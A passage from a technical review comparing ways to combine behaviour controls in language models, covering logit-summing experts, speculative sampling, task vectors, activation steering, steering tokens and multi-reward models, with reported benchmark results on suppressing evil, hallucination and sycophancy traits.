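When Kumar and colleagues added more specialists, performance fell sharply. The combined model often wrote what looked like a complete program and then continued with gibberish. They report no scores for these larger combinations.

A language model ends a reply by producing a special end token. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the specialists made conflicting predictions about when to produce it, and simple arithmetic shows how this could plausibly cause trouble. Suppose that at the end of a program, the base model gives even odds to stopping and continuing. One specialist makes stopping 16 times as likely as continuing, and a second makes continuing 8 times as likely as stopping. Together they give odds of 2 to 1 for stopping, so a system that always picks the most probable token will stop. If a third specialist also favours continuing by 8 to 1, the odds become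 1 to 4 and the text continues. None of the specialists would normally generate text past this point, so their predictions there may be poor.

They didn't test this explanation, and there is at least one other. Errors on rare tokens multiply with every specialist. The rule they describe doesn't first exclude tokens to which the base model gives a low probability, whereas DExperts does. If four specialists each made a meaningless token ten times as probable as the base model does, its weight would rise 10,000-fold, and a vocabulary contains thousands of such tokens.

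A simple test could distinguish the two explanations by running only the first complete program in each output. These programs should work if the specialists disagree only about when to stop, but many should still fail if the cause is errors on rare tokens. MOD's mixture of three Tulu models produced usable answers, but its weights sum to one, so neither effect can build up in the same way.

Proxy-tuning shows another way that stopping can depend on a control. It changed the most probable token at only 13.5 to 24.6 per cent of positions, depending on the test, and most often near the start of a reply. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that running the control for just the first few tokens, which would save a lot of computation, has limited effect because the raw model tends to fall into endless repetition. A base model that is already a trained assistant should need less help to finish its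 replies.

### Shared vocabularies and access to logits

Adding logits requires every model to divide text into the same tokens. Kumar and colleagues' program checks that all the vocabularies match before it combines anything. To work around mismatched vocabularies, Zhang and colleagues matched tokens once, in advance, by how similarly they are spelled. Their small Qwen expert then improved mathematics scores for models from Meta, Ai2 and LG. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids tokens by combining the models' predictions for the next byte. It used a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to proxy-tune Llama 3.1 8B, and the result consistently beat both Llama alone and the small expert.

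Limited access to the model is harder to work around. When Liu and colleagues applied proxy-tuning to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and couldn't continue a partly written reply, so they could only test it on multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter. Accuracy on questions about recent news rose from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent, using an expert trained on articles retrieved for those same questions. With an interface this limited, only the company that runs the model can steer a whole conversation, because it has all the logits.

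### Memory and running time

The control models must sit in memory beside the base model, and each keeps its own record of the text so far. One pair can fit without extra hardware. Zhang and colleagues went from 32 to 35 billion parameters on the same two graphics processors, though speed fell from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second. Ten such pairs would add 30 billion parameters, nearly doubling the total. If all ten experts came from one small model, that model could serve as the anti-expert for each of them. This would reduce the addition to 16.5 billion parameters, but the developer would lose the benefit of matched anti-experts.

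In the experiments with Llama 2, proxy-tuning took about 2.4 times as long as a fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters and about 1.5 times as long as one with 70 billion. Most of the delay came from running the three models one after another. Liu and colleagues found little difference in speed in a pilot test that used three processors at once.

*Speculative sampling* reduces the number of times a large model has to run. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. If the small model gives a token probability q and the large one gives it p, the program keeps the token with probability p / q, or always if p is larger. If it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave too little probability and discards the rest of the proposal. The final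 text has exactly the same distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

Dekoninck and colleagues extended this to formulas with several models. The program runs part of the formula for a few tokens, then uses the remaining models to check those tokens. In the earlier example with "great", "flawed" and "stupid", the base model can propose a token before the flattery control has run. The program always keeps "flawed" and "stupid", because the control makes both more probable, and it keeps "great" with probability 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.4. Overall, it keeps 70 per cent of proposals and replaces the rest with "flawed" or "stupid" in the ratio 3 to 2, so the final probabilities exactly match the steered ones.

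In tests of two formulas with four models each, speculative sampling cut the number of model calls per token from 4.00 to 1.32 for one formula and 1.44 for the other. Time per token fell from 97.0 milliseconds to 43.3 and 46.1, respectively. A single model without speculative sampling took 24.9 milliseconds. Part of the saving came from a simple autocompletion program that proposed tokens before any language model ran.

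The four models were a single chat model under different system prompts, so their predictions probably agreed more often than those of specialists trained on different data would. Some of the control strengths were also low, with values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.05 in the formula that needed less computation. The number of calls rises with control strength, because a stronger control rejects more of the proposed tokens. Controls built as classifiers save no calls, since the program must run them at every token. All four models were full-sized, though, and small control models would reduce the computation per call.

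## Whether combining outputs beats the alternatives

Most of these drawbacks arise because the control models have to run alongside the base model at every token. Developers can avoid this by combining the controls in the base model's weights, internal activations or input instead. They can also keep adding logits but train a single controller for all the behaviours.

| Where the controls combine | To add a behaviour | To remove one | Extra work per token |
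| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output logits | Train one control model | Drop its term | One run of every control model |
| Weights | Make one edit | Subtract the edit | None |
| Activations | Compute one vector | Stop adding it | Almost none |
| Learned input tokens | Train one token | Leave it out | A slightly longer input |
| One joint controller | Retrain on all behaviours | Set its weight to zero | One run of the controller |

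Removing a control is easy with every method. The methods differ more in how much work it takes to add one and in how much the controls interfere with one another.

### Adding edits to the weights

A *task vector* is a fine-tuned model's parameters minus the original model's. Adding it to the original model reproduces the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it should weaken the behaviour that fine-tuning taught. A developer can also add several task vectors at once, each scaled by a coefficient. If the coefficients sum to one, this is ordinary weight merging.

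The edited model runs as fast as the original, but each copy of the weights has one fixed set of strengths, so users who want different strengths need different copies. Summing logits instead allows the strengths to change with every request.

Edits to different layers also interact. Suppose two successive layers multiply their input by W₁ and then by W₂, and each of two edits changes one of them:

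(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂W₁ + Δ₂Δ₁

The last term appears only when both edits are present, and it is negligible when they are small. But real networks also have non-linear steps between layers, so the algebra does not guarantee that the edits' effects add exactly, as log-odds do at the output.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, tested such sums on three undesired traits: evil, hallucination and sycophancy. Their edits need no fine-tuning. They collect replies under system prompts that encourage a trait and under others that discourage it, average the activations at a given layer over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a *steering vector*. Activation steering adds a multiple of this vector to the layer's activations as the model writes, but Perin and colleagues build it into the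 weights:

W becomes W + α s qᵀ

Here s is the steering vector scaled to length one, α is the strength, and q is a vector calculated from W and the layer's average input. For an input x, the layer's output changes from Wx to Wx + α(q·x)s. The change is always along the steering vector, but its size depends on the input.

They tested suppression by subtracting the edits and then using system prompts that told the model to show the trait. GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 replies per trait from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning less of the trait. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests arithmetic, both scored as the percentage of correct answers. A dash means they didn't measure the trait.

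| Model and edits | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 95.42 | 97.53 | 92.06 | 68.26 | 77.10 |
| Evil | 0.49 | 93.79 | 71.32 | 68.34 | 76.72 |
| Hallucination | 26.22 | 1.85 | 50.57 | 68.47 | 78.54 |
| Sycophancy | 63.29 | 89.27 | 14.62 | 68.42 | 77.03 |
| Evil and hallucination | 0.14 | 1.51 | – | 68.48 | 77.71 |
| Evil and sycophancy | 0.69 | – | 13.10 | 68.42 | 76.65 |
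| Hallucination and sycophancy | – | 1.87 | 2.25 | 68.41 | 80.36 |
| All three edits | 0.03 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 68.36 | 79.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 69.85 | 79.94 | 64.72 | 71.83 | 78.54 |
| Evil | 0.17 | 69.79 | 37.46 | 71.54 | 77.56 |
| Hallucination | 0.02 | 0.14 | 6.61 | 69.73 | 72.63 |
| Sycophancy | 42.70 | 57.76 | 3.14 | 71.68 | 78.70 |
| Evil and hallucination | 0.00 | 0.39 | – | 69.64 | 72.55 |
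| Evil and sycophancy | 0.00 | – | 2.58 | 71.47 | 78.92 |
| Hallucination and sycophancy | – | 0.72 | 0.13 | 69.69 | 72.10 |
| All three edits | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 69.73 | 69.60 |

No edit seriously weakened another. On Llama, combining all three brought sycophancy down to 1.94, which is 12.68 points lower than with the sycophancy edit alone. The combination also raised Llama's score on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, from 77.10 without any edits to 79.15. On Qwen, it lowered the GSM8K score by 8.94 points, and the hallucination edit alone accounted for 5.91 of those.

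Combining the edits made Llama's replies less coherent. In the sycophancy test, the same judge scored coherence at 90.24 with the sycophancy edit alone and 61.14 with all three, so some replies may have counted as less sycophantic because they made less sense. On Qwen, coherence stayed at 88.33.

These edits combine well, but each can also affect behaviours it doesn't target. The hallucination edit alone cut Llama's evil score from 95.42 to 26.22, and on Qwen it suppressed evil as completely as the evil edit did. If we treat the scores as percentages, the hallucination and sycophancy edits shift the log-odds of sycophancy on Llama by −2.43 and −4.22 separately and by −6.22 together. The combined shift is close to the sum of the separate shifts, −6.65, even though each edit also changes the behaviour the other targets.

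All of this spillover was beneficial, perhaps because of how the test works. Every score comes from a model instructed to misbehave, so an edit that made the model less obedient to its system prompt would lower all three scores. On existing tests of moral judgement, truthfulness and sycophancy, the single edits improved Llama's scores by only 1.6 to 8.2 points.

### The same traits under trained edits and activation steering

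Perin and colleagues tested alternative methods on the same models, traits and questions. Their task vectors come from fine-tuning a model on replies that show the trait. Contrastive weight steering also fine-tunes a second model on replies without the trait and subtracts its weights from the first model's, much as an anti-expert's outputs are subtracted from an expert's. The next table gives the results on Llama with all three controls on.

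| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation steering | 17.05 | 56.22 | 28.34 | 67.04 | 55.04 |
| Task vectors | 0.25 | 44.71 | 6.16 | 59.62 | 32.90 |
| Contrastive weight steering | 0.00 | 5.55 | 5.50 | 61.39 | 1.52 |
| Training-free edits | 0.03 | 1.54 | 1.94 | 68.36 | 79.15 |

Task vectors are the closest of these to separately trained controls, and they did conflict. The hallucination vector alone had brought hallucination down to 26.02, but with the other two added it went back up to 44.71. Each vector alone had left GSM8K above 75, and the sum left it at 32.90. On Qwen, the sum of task vectors kept GSM8K at 74.00, so the damage depends heavily on the base model. (The collapse under contrastive weight steering isn't evidence of conflict, because its hallucination edit alone had already reduced GSM8K on Llama to 0.30.)

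The interaction is clearest with activation steering. On Qwen, the three steering vectors lowered the GSM8K score by 0.22, 4.24 and 2.95 points when applied separately, but by 72.32 points, to 6.22 per cent, when applied together. If the vectors point partly in the same direction, their sum is longer than any one of them and may push the activations outside the range that later layers normally receive.

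Perin and colleagues chose each method's strength for amplifying a single trait, then reversed its sign for suppression. They didn't tune any method for the combination, and lower strengths might have preserved more of the model's arithmetic ability. They left out control models that add logits, so their experiment only shows how steering through weights ranks against steering through activations, not how either ranks against combining outputs.

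### One classifier instead of several steering vectors

Steering vectors add exactly at the layer where they enter, but their effects on the text may not add up. Suppose a later unit outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and each of two vectors adds 0.8 to an input that starts at 0. Either vector alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise the input to 1.6 and the output to 0.6.

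Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, argue that fixed vectors are therefore the wrong tool for several attributes. Their method, K-Steering, trains one small non-linear network to recognise all the attributes from the model's activations. To steer, the program asks which small change to the current activations would most raise the network's scores for the wanted attributes and lower those for the unwanted ones, and moves the activations that way:

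a′ = a − α ∇L(a)

Here a is the activation, L is the average score of the unwanted attributes minus that of the wanted ones, and ∇L is the gradient of L. Because the classifier is non-linear, the steering direction depends on what the model is writing. If the classifier were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere and the method would reduce to adding fixed vectors.

K-Steering beat averaged steering vectors in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered one, two and three attributes at a time. The tests used six conversational tones and ten debating styles, with three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. A classifier other than the one used for steering, trained on separate data from the final layer, measured how much the probability of the wanted attributes rose.

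This is weaker support for the argument than it seems. In the main test, K-Steering takes a single gradient step. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so this step also averages one direction per attribute, and its advantage must come from adapting each direction to the context. Taking several steps could capture interactions between attributes, but the experiment that tried this covered only six pairs of debating styles, and the extra steps didn't clearly improve the results.

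The results were also weaker when a language model acted as judge. Oozeer and colleagues gave it the combinations on which the classifier had found the largest differences, and its choice of the better method matched the classifier's in 10 of 15 cases. With three attributes, it rated the plain vectors better in three of five cases. When Oozeer and colleagues applied both methods at every layer instead of one, neither was clearly better.

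The gains also shrink as attributes are added, but this isn't evidence of interference, because the largest possible gain shrinks too. On the OLMo model, K-Steering raised the probability of a wanted tone by 0.37 with one tone and by an average of 0.09 with three. The probabilities of the six tones sum to one, so three tones can average at most one third. From a starting average of one sixth, the largest possible gain is 0.83 for one tone and 0.17 for three, and K-Steering achieved about half of it in both cases.

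In a test for side effects on 171 MMLU questions, K-Steering left the scores unchanged, while averaged vectors lowered Llama's from 57.3 to as little as 52.8 per cent. Nobody has reported K-Steering results for several undesired behaviours at once. In a test of steering away from one attribute at a time, it beat plain vectors on six of the ten debating styles but did worse on most of the tones. It is also slightly less modular, because adding an attribute means retraining the shared classifier, although that network is small and takes little compute to train.

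### A learned token for "and"

A control can also be part of the model's input. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) start from ordinary instructions such as "Answer in French". For each instruction they train one artificial token, a vector inserted after the user's prompt. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the vector, until the model's next-token probabilities with the token match those with the written instruction.

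Putting two such tokens side by side works poorly, so they train one more token that stands for "and". They freeze the behaviour tokens, place the new one between them, and train it on pairs of behaviours so that the model's output matches its output when both instructions are written out. A penalty keeps the new token from resembling any of the behaviour tokens. The "and" token should then work for pairs it was never trained on.

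The 15 behaviours were languages, lengths, letter cases and numbers of sentences, all of which a program can check. Four of them, including German and title case, were not used to train the "and" token. The table gives the percentage of replies from Qwen3-8B that met every request. "New" combinations include at least one of those four behaviours.

| Method | Two, familiar | Two, new | Three, familiar | Three, new |
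| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Tokens without "and" | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Tokens with "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Tokens with "and", plus instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |
| Merged weight adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |

Written instructions involve no training, yet they also did much worse on the new combinations, so those four behaviours must be harder. The fair comparison is therefore between methods in the same column, where the "and" token adds 26 points to the hardest case and the tokens beat written instructions by about 5 points on both kinds of new combination.

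The separately trained tokens conflicted, but a small amount of joint training on pairs repaired much of the damage without retraining the tokens. No one seems to have tried an equivalent for added logits, such as training a small correction on pairs of controls and reusing it for new ones.

The advantage over plain instructions doesn't always hold. On Llama 8B, instructions did slightly better on new combinations, with 67.8 against 67.0 per cent for two behaviours and 40.2 against 39.5 for three. Using both methods together raised these to 76.3 and 52.9. Rearranging three tokens changed Qwen's accuracy by up to 25.5 points on average, and rearranging written instructions changed it by 18.1. Adding logits avoids this sensitivity to order because the sum is the same in any order.

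Merging weight adapters did worst in the table, although Radevski and colleagues trained the adapters with the same objective as the tokens. The researchers left out standard activation steering because earlier work had found it much weaker than written instructions for behaviours of this kind. They included LM-Steer, which steers at the output through the word embeddings. It met both requests in only 13.4 per cent of new pairs, but its replies also averaged 1.3 out of 5 for quality, so it may fail even when steering a single behaviour.

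### Separate reward models and a joint one

The closest rival to separately trained control models keeps the addition of logits and changes only the training. In *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024), each control is a language model trained as a reward model. Its reward for a reply is the log-probability it gives that reply, and training on pairs of replies raises the reward of the preferred one above that of the other. Because a reply's log-probability is a sum over tokens, the model also supplies a score for every possible next token. With several rewards, the rule is

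P(v) ∝ P_base(v) × P₁(v)^(α₁/β) × P₂(v)^(α₂/β) × …

This is a product of experts with no anti-experts. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward r can be turned into a log-probability, without changing which replies are more likely, by subtracting the constant log Σ exp(r). The proof concerns whole replies, so the gap between sequence-level and token-level products remains.

GenARM trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, both from Alpaca-7B, and used them together to steer Alpaca-7B. In GPT-4's judgements on 500 prompts, this gave better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than weight merging, and similar ones to retraining the whole model for each weighting. The same 7-billion-parameter reward models could also steer a 65-billion-parameter base model, which weight merging can't do because it needs specialist models of the same size as the base.

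Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, argue that separately trained reward models may conflict when their outputs are added. They instead train a single reward model that takes the requested weights as an input. During training, they draw random weights and update the model using the sum of the losses for the different rewards, weighted in those proportions. The weights act through a small matrix inside the model's adapter, so *UniARM* (2026), a successor, describes PARM as combining the preferences in parameter space. The trained reward model still steers the base model by adding logits, as before.

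Lin and colleagues compared four methods on Alpaca-7B with the same safety data, at 11 weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Hypervolume measures the range of reward combinations that a method can match or exceed. The inner product multiplies each reward by its requested weight, adds the results, and averages this sum over the weightings.

| Method | Where the behaviours combine | Hypervolume | Inner product |
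| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight merging | Weights of two specialists | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| MOD | Logits of two specialists | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | Logits of two reward models | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| PARM with a simpler adapter | Inside one reward model | 101.81 | 1.62 |
| PARM | Inside one reward model | 113.38 | 2.59 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison between combining outputs and combining weights, because both methods used specialists from the same training recipe. Adding logits did better on both measures, which Shi and colleagues also found when they introduced MOD.

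The inner product is meant to measure how well replies follow the requested weights, but it also goes up whenever rewards go up. A model that earned 3 on both rewards regardless of the weights would score 3, higher than every method in the table.

PARM's lead over GenARM doesn't show that separate training was the problem. Lin and colleagues also trained PARM for two passes over the data, compared with one for GenARM's reward models, and gave it a different kind of adapter. A jointly trained version of PARM with a simpler adapter beats GenARM by only 2.5 points of hypervolume, while PARM itself beats it by 14. The other 11.6 points come from the adapter's design. Measured by inner product, the simpler version closes a little under half of the gap.

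Another possible reason GenARM followed the requested weights so poorly is that its harmlessness control was too weak. Xu and colleagues let the harmlessness coefficient go up to 5, but in the later comparison the coefficients summed to 1, so none exceeded 1.

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues gave every method one pass over the data. They used reward models with 1.1 billion parameters to steer Llama 2 7B Chat for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. PARM's hypervolume was 82.12 and GenARM's was 44.38. With three rewards, hypervolume is measured in three dimensions, so an advantage of 23 per cent along each one would produce this gap. The gap is still substantial, but the methods again used different adapters. An experiment to isolate the effect of separate training would need to keep the reward models, adapters and number of passes the same, and change only whether the models are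 trained alone or as a sum.

Joint training reduced generation time only modestly, because most of the computation goes into running the base model. Generating 512 tokens took 38.96 seconds with PARM's shared model and 48.39 seconds with GenARM's three reward models. PARM is also less modular, since adding a behaviour means retraining the shared model.

### What the comparisons hold constant

All five sets of experiments compare methods on the same base models, but they differ in almost everything else, so scores from one set can't be compared with scores from another.

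| Experiments | Same training data for each method | Behaviours | Control models that add logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perin and colleagues | Yes, from one pool of replies | Three undesired traits | No |
| Oozeer and colleagues | Unclear | Tones and debating styles | No |
| Radevski and colleagues | Yes for tokens and adapters | Language, length and format | No |
| Xu and colleagues, GenARM | Yes | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Yes |
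| Lin and colleagues | Yes, but not always for equal time | Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | Yes |

Combining outputs has compared well with merging weights, but only in tests on broad qualities that a developer wants more of. The one experiment on several undesired traits did not test combining outputs, and its best method was a kind of weight edit that neither Shi and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues tested. Adding a DExperts pair for each of the experiment's three traits would provide the missing comparison. Perin and colleagues already have the data to train these pairs, because their method starts by collecting replies with and without each trait.
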